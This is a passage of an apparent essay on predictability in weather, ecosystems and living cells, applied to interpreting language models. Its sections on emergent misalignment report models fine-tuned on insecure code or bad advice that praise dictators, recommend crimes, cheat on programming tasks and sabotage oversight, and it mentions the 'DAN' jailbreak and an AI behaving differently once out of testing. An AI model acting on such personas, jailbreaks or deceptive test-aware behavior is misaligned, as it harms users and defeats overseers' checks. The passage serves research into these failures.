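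The usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be forecast is about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim trace this figure, often credited to Lorenz, to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early model in which errors doubled every five days. Vonich and Hakim also note that Lorenz's 1969 model left out processes that matter in the atmosphere, as he later acknowledged. More recent estimates are somewhat longer. In one set of simulations, errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

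### Thirty days, if the answer is known

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind. GraphCast uses the current state of the atmosphere and its state six hours ago to predict its state six hours from now. Feeding the predictions back into the model gives longer forecasts, much as a language model extends a text token by token. The version they used has 36.7 million weights and was trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015.

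For 732 starting times in 2020, they kept the weights fixed and used gradient descent to adjust the starting state so that the whole forecast came closer to ERA5's record of the actual weather. The error at day ten fell by 86% on average, and by 77% in the least successful case. Longer forecasts required adjustments too fine for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. With 64-bit arithmetic, forecasts from 61 of the starting times were as accurate on day 15 as ordinary forecasts on day 5. By the usual standard they stayed useful for 27.5 days, and they still had some skill at 33 days.

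No forecaster could use this method, because it needs the weather of the following weeks as an input. Forecasters could apply the average of all the corrections in advance, but that reduced the error by only 1 to 2%. The improved starting states also worked much less well in another network, Pangu-Weather from the Chinese company Huawei. Its improvement peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%. Part of the gap has ordinary causes, such as Pangu-Weather taking in one starting state instead of two. But the adjustments may also have been compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

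*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) followed this up in November for 36 starting dates in 2017. It kept the starting state fixed and instead fitted a small correction to the model's weights for each date. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers reduced the ten-day error by 86%, and one with only 1,536 reduced it by 71%. An error in the starting state and an error in the model can therefore explain the same forecast error equally well, so a better fit does not show which one caused it.

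Then they adjusted the starting state and the weights together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. On their own, the resulting starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%. The first method, without this restriction, had reduced them by 79% and 14%. When they also used the corrected weights, the reduction in GraphCast's error rose to 75%. So most of the first method's gain seems to have been specific to GraphCast.

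Vonich and Hakim first argued that the atmosphere must be predictable at large scales for about a month, since their forecasts followed the real weather and not just another run of the model. They are now less sure, because they can't distinguish correcting the forecast from overfitting it to one known month of weather.

### Nobody tracks molecules

Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that meteorologists do not trace the molecules in air (about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ per cubic centimeter), but the standard method of forecasting is to solve equations for the forces on each parcel of air, not to extrapolate from large patterns. This is a mechanistic explanation at the level of fluids. Forecasters can ignore individual molecules because each one collides with others billions of times a second, so a small parcel settles almost immediately into a state that temperature, pressure and wind describe well.

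Weather does not count against mechanistic explanation, but it shows that the level of description matters. For a neural network, the candidate levels include single weights, neurons, features, circuits and the patterns across many neurons that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. Nobody has shown that the details average out at any of these levels as reliably as they do in air.

Recent weather models still depend on physics, although they seem at first to support Hendrycks and Hiscott better than the older ones do. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather contain no fluid equations. According to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), networks of this kind now beat the best physics-based models on many measures and need far less computing power to run. Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast well from past data alone, and one estimate was that it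 would take 10³⁰ years of records. The networks learned from about 40 years of records, but a physics-based model helped to produce them. A set of 36.7 million weights is also not a compact explanation of the weather, and someone who wants to know why a storm turned north still needs the fluid equations.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found that a more detailed description can give worse forecasts. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. When each was run by itself, the 24-hour network made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for only 2.0 days. Tiny errors also grew much faster in the 1-hour network, somewhat as Lorenz described. The networks with longer steps apparently learn how small, fast processes affect large weather systems without reproducing the rapid growth of small errors.

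This comparison has a weakness, because the 1-hour network must run 24 times as often and its own errors may accumulate. An experiment on a toy system, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, helps distinguish the two explanations. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at long time steps, forecast those variables about seven times as accurately as networks trained on everything at the shortest step. Networks that never saw the fast variables mostly kept their slow error growth even at the shortest step, so the number of steps is not the only cause. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four newer weather networks also lack the fast early growth of very small errors.

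A coarser level can therefore be better for prediction, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect. But it can also fail on edge cases, which is the drawback they attribute to short explanations. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite several studies in which weather networks failed to forecast extreme events unlike any in their training data.

### Average weather and average loss

Chaos makes it impossible to predict whether it will rain in Madrid on a given day in July ten years from now, but July will almost certainly be drier than November. Averages over many days are still predictable because they depend on things like sunlight, oceans and mountains, and hardly at all on today's weather.

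Scaling laws are the closest thing to this in the study of language models. A common form is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *L* is the average loss after training, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set became, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. In the best-known version, from DeepMind in 2022, α and β are both close to 0.3, so doubling the number of weights shrinks the second term by about a fifth. Companies can train small models, fit the constants, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before they pay for it.

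The scaling law is a compact explanation of average loss, which a rare behavior barely affects. Suppose one token in ten million of the test text is the first word of a harmful answer. One model gives this word a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.999. Their losses on that token differ by 6.9, but their average losses differ by only 0.0000007. Even a perfectly accurate scaling law might therefore not distinguish the dangerous model from the safe one.

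Climatologists can choose which statistics to study. To find out how often a river floods, they can study floods directly instead of inferring the rate from the planet's average temperature. Researchers can similarly measure how often a language model gives harmful answers to a sample of prompts. But unlike a storm, a user can search for weaknesses, and a rate measured on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to what happens when someone keeps trying different prompts until one works.

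### Looking for chaos in language models

If language models are chaotic in the way weather is, tiny differences inside them should grow until the outputs are unrelated. Such differences are always available because computers round numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰, which gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A forward pass adds up billions of numbers, and adding them in a different order gives slightly different activations.

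Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied what happens to such differences within one forward pass of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They made small changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens at the first layer, and measured how much the final activations changed. In one test on Llama, changes smaller than about 10⁻¹⁰ usually left every bit of the result the same. Slightly larger changes set off a cascade of rounding errors in the early layers, and the output moved by a similar amount whatever the direction of the original change. With changes as large as 0.1, rounding no longer mattered, and the output moved most when the change was in a direction to which the network itself is sensitive.

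Islam and colleagues call the middle range chaotic and report output changes up to millions of times as large as the input changes. But the input changes were so small that the final activations never moved by more than about 0.015 in their main tests, which can affect the choice of token only when two tokens are almost exactly tied. They constructed such a tie for the prompt "The capital of France is", where one token is normally well ahead, and found that the top token flipped back and forth under changes of less than 10⁻⁸. When they averaged 100 runs with a little random noise added, the erratic behavior mostly went away and the measured sensitivity was close to the value calculated from the network's derivatives. The roughness therefore seems to come from the arithmetic, and the function the network approximates looks smooth.

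Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, had earlier concluded that language models are chaotic systems. In the 40-layer Qwen2-14B, they found that the size of the activations grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.32 per layer up to layer 9 and 1.08 after that. This measurement does not establish chaos, because a difference between two runs that grows at the same rate as the activations stays the same relative to them. The researchers also report that small changes at the start have a substantial effect on reasoning.

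A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so differences have little time to grow, but a chain of thought can be thousands of tokens long. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made very small changes to a prompt's embeddings, each slightly different, and had a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights answer each version, always taking the most probable token. They then compared the text and activations across runs.

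In about 90% of the pairs, the two runs began with identical text. While the text matched, the difference between their activations stayed small and sometimes shrank. Once the runs produced different tokens, they separated quickly because each was now processing a different text. Jaca and colleagues could not find a reliable rate of exponential growth because the separation came in jumps. Within a single pass, differences grew in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, they were almost exactly proportional to the size of the original change.

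Choosing a token can remove small differences between runs, a little like the correction of voltages in a digital computer. If two runs choose the same token, they feed exactly the same token back in, even if their probabilities differed slightly. The remaining difference survives only because the model keeps using its stored activations from earlier tokens. Jaca and colleagues checked this by limiting how many earlier tokens the model could use. With medium-length windows, the altered prompt left the window before it had changed any token, and the runs never separated.

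### Loops that really are chaotic

Some newer methods feed back an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities, instead of choosing one token, so small differences are no longer rounded away. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) studied such loops in fifteen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. He kept the prompt fixed and fed back one averaged token at a time. He also varied the temperature, which controls how evenly the probability is spread over the tokens, and in many runs added a fixed vector to the activations to push the model toward a topic.

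At some settings the loop repeated a phrase such as "is it is it" forever. At others it never repeated and was chaotic by the standard test, which is that tiny differences grow exponentially on average. Very high temperatures rule out chaos because the average then hardly depends on the input. Very low temperatures usually do too, because one token gets nearly all the probability and the loop behaves as if it were choosing tokens. In one closely studied region of the smallest model's settings, 30% of the points were chaotic.

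The chaotic loops were very sensitive to rounding. Jones ran each loop twice from the same start, changing only how many other loops the computer processed alongside it, which affects the rounding. The two runs drifted apart by more than 1% in 190 of 192 chaotic loops, but in only 10 of 192 repeating loops. Much about this system is still predictable. Just past the setting at which a repeating phrase disappears, the loop stays near the old phrase for a while before leaving it. A short formula that uses only derivatives of the network predicted how long the loop would stay. In tests against a simplified version of the loop, the prediction was correct to within one step in 42 of 48 cases.

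Ordinary text generation is much steadier. Jones changed the batch size for Qwen2.5-7B on 256 school mathematics problems, with the model writing out its reasoning and always taking the most probable token, and only 2.3% of the final answers changed. In three models trained to reason at length, with tokens sampled randomly, between 10% and 22% changed. All of these changes were on problems where at least one run hit its length limit, and none were on the 477 problems where both runs finished. This zero rate is not a reliable estimate for completed reasoning, because when Jones gave one of the models a much higher limit, 17% of its answers still changed.

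*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) helps explain why reasoning models vary more. The two most probable tokens are often nearly tied in their output, so at many points a rounding error can change which one is chosen. The paper compares 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds more finely than the common 16-bit formats, removed nearly all the variation.

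### A known start and a repeatable run

A commercial model may give different answers to the same prompt even when a user asks for the most probable token every time. The answer can depend on how busy the server is, because the server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests affects how it splits up the sums in the forward pass. Many engineers blamed processors finishing their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that the forward pass usually does its additions in a fixed order for a given batch.

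The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an implementation in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. When Jones kept the shapes of the matrices fixed, and with them the order of addition, all 448 loops he tested, including the chaotic ones, were identical to the last bit on a second run. Different hardware or a different number format can still change the result. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) offers a correction that reduces the differences between formats but does not guarantee identical output.

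Meteorologists cannot measure the whole atmosphere exactly or rerun last Tuesday's weather to see whether a storm takes the same path. An engineer with access to a language model knows every weight and every token of the prompt, and can store the random numbers used to pick tokens. The engineer can then find out what the model will write by running an identical copy first, even if the process is chaotic. Rewording a prompt may still change the answer completely, but the engineer can read the new wording, whereas the errors that spoil a weather forecast are too small to measure.

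## Ecosystems: interventions with unforeseen effects

Meteorologists know the equations for moving air, but ecologists have nothing as reliable for a forest or a lake. People still want ecologists to predict what will happen when a new species arrives or the climate warms. Beckage, Gross and Kauffman (2011) argue in *The limits to prediction in ecological systems* that better models often won't help because many ecosystems are computationally irreducible. Park applies this argument to AI to argue against mechanistic interpretability.

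### Why ecosystems are hard to predict

Beckage and colleagues start from Lorenz's distinction between realized and intrinsic predictability. Realized predictability is how well people can forecast a system with the models and data they have, and intrinsic predictability is how well they could forecast it with the best possible model. If a forecast fails because the model is poor, ecologists can improve it, but they can do much less if the system's intrinsic predictability is low.

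Beckage and colleagues think intrinsic predictability is low in ecology partly because nobody can specify a species' niche in advance. A niche is the set of conditions and resources a species depends on, and which of them matter most can change with the climate or neighboring species. Communities also involve many possible interactions, since ten species form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and a new species can change how the others affect each other. Finally, living things create new niches. Once trees existed, plants could grow on their branches and animals could live in the canopy, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have predicted this. They conclude that watching an introduced species may be the only way to find out whether it will become invasive.

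The loss of the large blue butterfly from Britain shows how indirect the effects of one change can be. The myxoma virus reached the country in 1953 and killed nearly all the rabbits within a few years. Farmers had also stopped grazing many steep hillsides, so the grass grew taller and shaded the soil. Other ants replaced *Myrmica sabuleti*, a red ant that needs warm soil. Large blue caterpillars spend most of their lives in the nests of *M. sabuleti*, eating its grubs, and few survive with other ants. By 1979 the butterfly had died out in Britain.

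The ecologist Jeremy Thomas worked out the role of the ant in the 1970s, too late to save the British population. Conservationists then restored short turf at chosen sites and brought in large blues from Sweden, and the butterfly has bred in Britain again since the 1980s. Beckage and colleagues accept that ecologists can often explain a cascade in hindsight, but warn that these explanations may not help them predict anything. The explanation did help in this case, but only with the same butterfly, and knowing about the ant would not help anyone predict the effects of the next virus.

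### Does this meet the formal definition?

The formal definition covers every program that could compute a process's result, so we can apply it only after writing down the rule the process follows. Nobody has written down that rule for a forest, so nobody can check whether a faster program exists.

Most of the reasons Beckage and colleagues give concern obstacles other than irreducibility. If ecologists don't know which parts of a niche matter, or how two species that have never met will interact, they don't know the rule. A person who had never seen the table for rule 90 could not predict its rows either, although rule 90 has a shortcut. The creation of new niches fits the definition of irreducibility even less well. A cell in rule 110 is always 0 or 1, but Beckage and colleagues claim that nobody can list an ecosystem's possible states in advance. This may be a more serious obstacle than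 irreducibility.

Irreducibility also concerns the number of steps a computation takes, so a fast computer running rule 110 can reach row one million before a slow one. It therefore does not imply Beckage and colleagues' claim that we can learn an irreducible system's future only by letting it evolve at its own pace. We have to wait for an ecosystem because nobody can build a good enough copy and run it faster.

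Their main illustration, which Park reproduces, is a three-color cellular automaton that produces very different patterns when one starting cell changes. This shows sensitivity to the starting state, which is closer to chaos than to irreducibility.

Even a system that met the definition could be predictable in the ordinary sense. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) examines several versions of irreducibility in *Setting the Demons Loose* and concludes that they rule out prediction only if it has to cover every case, reach indefinitely far into the future or be perfectly precise. No science predicts anything that well, and forecasters instead grade how accurate their predictions are. For each forecast, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened, then averages these sums over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. Suppose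 it rains ten days in a row and two forecasters each get six of the days right. A forecaster who was always 60% confident scores 0.48, while one who was always 90% confident scores 0.66. An ecologist could similarly make useful predictions by giving well-judged odds that each newly arrived plant will spread, without being certain about any of them.

### The forest and the gap

Beckage and colleagues accept that some coarse predictions work. When a large tree falls, seedlings compete for the light, and it may be impossible to predict which species will fill the gap. But the overall mix of species in the forest can be roughly predictable, like the pressure of a gas.

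Suppose oaks fill 30% of the gaps in a forest canopy, and each gap is independent of the others. Out of 1,000 gaps, oaks will then usually fill between about 270 and 330, although the outcome of any single gap is still uncertain. This calculation assumes independence, and Beckage and colleagues doubt that most ecosystems have enough of it. Acorns land near oaks, so an oak that fills one gap makes oaks more likely in the next one, and chance variation averages out more slowly.

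Other writers are more hopeful. Pennekamp (2017) contrasts this pessimism with work showing that mechanistic models can make precise and reliable predictions in ecology. Elliott-Graves (2023), in *Ecological Complexity*, attributes the difficulty to causal heterogeneity: ecological systems behave differently across places and times, so a finding from one lake may not hold in another. But Elliott-Graves thinks ecologists have the tools to deal with this.

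### Park's argument and the replies

In *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), Peter Park argues that the same reasons for irreducibility probably apply to an advanced AI together with its environment. If so, the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is to run it in that exact environment, and reading its internal data offers no shortcut.

Park allows that coarse models can sometimes predict a little. One of his examples is Fisher's principle, which explains why most sexually reproducing species have about as many male as female offspring. If males are rarer, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who produce more sons have more grandchildren until the numbers even out. The argument doesn't depend on particular genes, but it predicts almost nothing else about the animal. Park would similarly base AI safety on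 simple measures, such as limiting which actions an AI can take.

Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, agreed that nobody will predict an advanced AI's every action without running it, but he thought some important coarse facts might still be easy to extract. For example, researchers might find a computation that seems to check whether the AI is still in a test, change its output, and see the AI start trying to scam people. Jenner called this example unrealistically optimistic but saw nothing in Park's argument that ruled it out. Park answered that researchers would have to be extremely lucky, and that they should put more effort into running AIs safely, as virologists do with dangerous viruses. Jenner replied that running an AI safely would not reveal that it was deceptive unless the researchers could fool it into thinking it had a real chance to act.

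Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organization METR, objected that the argument proves too much, because we can predict a lot about people from their goals, habits and knowledge even though their brains are very complex. Park agreed completely and said his main point was that it is hard to identify a person's intentions from the brain alone. This concedes a good deal, because if goals predict behavior, a compact explanation exists. The remaining question is whether researchers can find it in the internals.

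Another commenter noticed that Park sometimes asked for predictions that are likely to hold in new conditions and sometimes for predictions guaranteed to hold. Almost no science offers guarantees. Outside familiar conditions, coarse models work poorly in ecology and fairly well in chemistry, so the commenter thought it unhelpful to sort systems into reducible and irreducible. Neural networks are complicated, like ecosystems, but experiments on them are easy to reproduce, as in chemistry.

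In his fullest defense, a reply to someone else, Park argued that researchers know a network's internals but not the environment in which people will use it, so any account of the internals is guaranteed to hold only where they have tested it. They cannot test some environments, such as a world in which someone has broken RSA encryption. He also expected deceptive intent to be a fine-grained trait inside a network, like the sex drive in a genome, which involves many genes interacting with each other and with the surroundings.

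The point about unknown environments is correct, but it applies just as much to running the model as to examining its internals. A test in January cannot include a software tool that comes out in June. An explanation of how the model works might still hold when the tool arrives. Someone who learns from a thermostat's wiring that it turns on the heating below 18°C can say, without forecasting the weather, what it will do on the coldest day on record, unless the cold breaks it. Researchers can investigate whether traits such as deceptiveness are fine-grained inside a network, and a discovery in 2025 provided a related case.

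### Narrow training, broad effects

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw and did not mention it. When they then asked the model about subjects unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, some of its answers praised dictators or recommended crimes. They named this effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means roughly that a model acts against human interests or its developers' intentions.

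*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate, because Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterward for their interesting answers. Training on secure code did not produce the effect. The effect also largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the code cannot be the whole cause.

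The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. When they asked a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, it first suggested robbing a bank. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also produced the effect, even though a reward carries much less information than a written example.

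But the same intervention can affect models differently, somewhat as lakes can respond differently to the same change. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on insecure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their training runs. Smaller models can become misaligned when trained on bad medical or financial advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is also highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

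### One direction and a few features

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activations using a few active features from a long list, in this case 2.1 million. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on the test questions. They then added each feature to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and identified the ten with the strongest effect.

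The most powerful one, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is normally active on text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm.

This suggests a short explanation. A model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, because this lowers the loss, and those characters also behave badly on other subjects. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), later work found that different fine-tuned models converge on a shared direction for general misalignment. That work also found that this broad solution is more stable and has a lower loss than one specific to the narrow task.

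Nadaf tested a similar idea on a model with 14 billion weights. The model read identical text twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as cautious. For each of four unrelated subjects, the differences between the model's activations gave four directions out of a possible 5,120, and these overlapped heavily across subjects. When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the extracted directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

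Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied three versions of a smaller model to find which attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, were responsible for misaligned answers. In the version trained on risky financial advice, restoring the original outputs of five of the model's 576 heads reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%. In the version trained on medical advice, they fell only from 38.9% to 22.9%. The tests used nine prompts, so the exact figures may not hold up, but replacing random heads had a much smaller effect.

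These results are evidence against Park's expectation that such traits must be fine-grained inside a network, although a villainous persona is not the same as a plan to deceive. The short explanation also leaves out a lot. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior in models trained on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. Wang and colleagues found that no single feature reproduced the mix of behaviors in any of their models. The changes also extend beyond a few features. In four models studied in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), between 7% and 27% of features changed their activity, though a small fraction accounted for most of the change.

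### Before the surprise or after it?

Researchers found the explanation after they had seen the surprising behavior. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew which behavior to look for and had questions that brought it out. Nadaf's directions were in the model before any fine-tuning, but Nadaf knew from earlier work to look for personas.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict 20 to 50% of the variation in how well aligned its answers to different questions would be afterwards. But they had to fit their predictive formula to scores from models that were already misaligned, so nobody could have used it to foresee the first case.

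Such information would have been hard to use, as another of Nadaf's measurements shows. Nadaf calculated how far the first step of fine-tuning would push the model toward misaligned answers. For identical code, the push was slightly stronger when the examples didn't present it as educational. But ordinary harmless chat gave a stronger push than insecure code, so screening training data with this measure would have flagged the wrong dataset.

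Now that researchers know what to look for, they can sometimes predict misalignment before tests detect it. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples and found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% were bad. Their tests detected no misalignment until the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

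Researchers can also screen the data itself. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes how Chen and colleagues use persona vectors, directions that correspond to character traits, to find examples that will give a model a particular trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this catches some examples that content filters miss.

As with the large blue, an explanation found too late for the first case is useful for later cases of the same kind. New kinds are harder to foresee. When Wang and colleagues compared activity on the training data alone, without the test questions, the toxic persona feature still ranked among the 100 that had changed most. Someone examining those features might have become suspicious. But the researchers don't know how to identify which features cause harm without knowing what harm to test for. They were themselves surprised when a version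 of GPT-4o without safety training recommended suicide to users who had not asked about it.

### Undoing a change

Repairs can have side effects too. When Nadaf removed the persona directions during fine-tuning, the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior that the training was meant to teach. Three attempts to edit the weights after fine-tuning left the misaligned tendency in place. But Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misaligned answers from a model trained on insecure code by training it further on about 120 examples of secure code. Training on correct health advice removed almost as many, but left the model more likely to write insecure code.

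Researchers can try all these repairs on the same model because they can copy it. Schreiber and Goldstein trained copies of each model on secure and insecure code, saving each copy every five steps during runs of about 40 steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8, before any significant misalignment appeared, so an engineer could go back to that point and end the training there. Conservationists could not return Britain to 1952 and try a weaker virus, so they had to change the hillsides as they found them and wait several summers for results.

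The environment where people use a model is more like the hillside. Engineers can simulate parts of it, but they cannot copy millions of users or undo what a model has already told them. Users also create new situations, somewhat as trees created new niches. After ChatGPT came out, people invented a prompt that told it to play "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), a character with no safety rules. Restoring an older copy of ChatGPT would not have removed DAN from the internet. When Wang and colleagues later rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, the models sometimes mentioned DAN in their chains of thought, presumably because the name had entered their training text.

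## Living cells: explaining parts and simulating the whole

Biologists often take one interaction out of a cell and study it alone, which ecologists can seldom do with a forest. Biologists have thousands of short, well-tested accounts of what particular genes and proteins do, and some have tried to combine such accounts into a simulation of a complete cell.

### How a bacterium switches to lactose

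The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* grows best on glucose but can also live on lactose, the sugar in milk. To use lactose, it needs a permease, a protein that carries lactose into the cell, and an enzyme, β-galactosidase, that splits lactose into simpler sugars. The genes for both lie side by side on the DNA. Together with the DNA that controls them, they form the lac operon. François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained how the operon works around 1960.

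To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into messenger RNA, using an enzyme called RNA polymerase. Ribosomes then read the RNA and build the protein. When there is no lactose, a repressor protein binds to a short piece of DNA called the operator and blocks the polymerase. When lactose enters, β-galactosidase turns some of it into a related sugar that binds to the repressor and makes it detach, so the polymerase can copy the genes. Glucose keeps the genes mostly off even when lactose is present. Like the rule of a cellular automaton, this account fits in a table, with one entry for each of the four combinations of lactose and glucose. The genes are fully on only when lactose is present and glucose is absent.

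The account also predicts what happens when a part breaks. A cell without a working repressor gene makes the enzymes all the time. Adding a good copy of that gene on a separate piece of DNA restores control, because the repressor drifts through the cell and finds the operator. A damaged operator also leaves the genes on, but adding a good operator elsewhere does not help, because an operator affects only the DNA next to it. Experiments confirm these predictions. Laboratories also attach the operator to genes unrelated to lactose and turn them on with IPTG, an artificial chemical that releases the repressor from the operator.

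The table leaves out a good deal. If the repressor never came off the DNA by chance, the cell would have no permease and lactose could not get in. At low doses of an artificial inducer, some cells switch on fully while genetically identical neighbors stay off, because a cell that happens to make a few permeases takes in more inducer, which leads it to make more permeases.

Part of the textbook mechanism was also wrong. Glucose keeps the genes off mostly by stopping the permease from bringing lactose in. Biologists long thought that it acted mainly by lowering the level of cAMP, a signaling molecule that helps the polymerase attach, but in 1996 Japanese researchers found about as much cAMP in cells growing on glucose as in cells growing on lactose. The table had given the right answers all along, so its accuracy did not prove that the mechanism was correct.

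### The first simulation of a whole cell

In 1984 the biophysicist Harold Morowitz proposed studying mycoplasmas, which are among the smallest bacteria. According to American Scientist's *Imitation of Life* (2013), he estimated that such a cell has about 600 proteins and concluded that "the logic of life can be written in 600 steps." He also thought a computer model of the cell was feasible.

*A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2012) presented a model of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a human parasite with 525 genes. The model divides the cell's activities into 28 processes and uses the mathematics that suits each one. For example, it treats the breakdown of RNA as a series of random events, but calculates metabolism as the most efficient use of the available nutrients. For each simulated second, the program uses a shared record of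 the cell's state to calculate each process's contribution separately, then updates the record. The simulated cell divides after about nine hours, or 32,000 updates.

The model has more than 1,900 parameters, drawn from over 900 publications. A program with that many adjustable numbers could fit almost anything. Markus Covert, who led the project, told American Scientist that nearly all the values came directly from measurements. But many of those measurements came from other species, and some contradicted each other. For example, the measured DNA content of a mycoplasma cell was less than a third of the calculated mass of its chromosome. Karr and colleagues had to adjust such numbers until the 28 parts of the model were consistent.

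The simulated cells grew at the right rate and had roughly the right chemical composition, though the researchers had used these data to build the model. A harder test was to delete each gene in turn and see whether the simulated cell survived. The results agreed with experiment for 79% of genes. Guessing "essential" every time would have scored about as well, because the experiment behind the test data had found 382 of 482 protein-coding genes essential, which is also 79%. However, the simulation picked out dispensable genes far more often than chance would explain. When the researchers measured the growth of 12 strains with one disabled gene each, the model's predictions were consistent with the results for eight. The model also failed to account for roughly half of the energy the cell produces.

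Some of the simulation's errors were useful. Simulated cells without the gene *lpdA* died, but real ones survived with severely impaired growth. The researchers searched the genome for a protein that might do the missing protein's job and found one, Nox, with a similar sequence. They calculated that Nox would have to work at only about 5% of its maximum capacity to keep the cell growing at the observed rate.

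### The minimal cell

Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a simple cell by removing genes from another mycoplasma until nearly all those left were necessary. They announced the result, JCVI-syn3.0, in 2016. According to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, they could not give a specific function to 149 of its genes, or 31%, and could not assign 79 of these even to a broad category. A slightly larger version, JCVI-syn3A, has a more regular shape and 493 genes. Of these, 452 code for proteins, and 87 of those proteins have no clear function.

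*Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of the minimal cell JCVI-syn3A with more than 7,000 reactions. One version tracked where molecules were, but only for the first 20 minutes of the cell's life, and the other ran for a whole cell cycle but treated the cell as well stirred. The simulated cell membrane doubled its area in 98 minutes on average, close to the 105 minutes that real cells take to double in number. Messenger RNA lasted two minutes on average, as it does in a related species. However, the amounts of many small molecules varied too much from cell to cell, probably because the model lacked most of the controls a real cell has. The model also underestimated how much DNA copying is under way at once.

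*Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, which follows the cell in three dimensions until it divides. It reproduces measured ribosome counts and RNA lifetimes, and predicts how unequally a cell shares its contents between its daughters. Random events make each run different, but the average cell cycle over 50 runs was within two minutes of the real one. According to *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026), the team repeatedly refined the simulation against experiments, so this close match is not purely a prediction. Nobody knows how this bacterium separates its two chromosomes, and ScienceBlog reports that the model relies partly on an artificial force to do so. The model also produces too little of some large proteins because it allows only one ribosome at a time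 to read each messenger RNA.

None of these programs runs faster than a real cell. The 2012 model took about as long to run as *M. genitalium* takes to divide, and the 2026 model needs six days to simulate 105 minutes, which makes it about 80 times slower than the cell it simulates. Faster computers could change that, but for now anyone who only wants to know when a cell will divide is better off watching it.

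### Explaining the simulation

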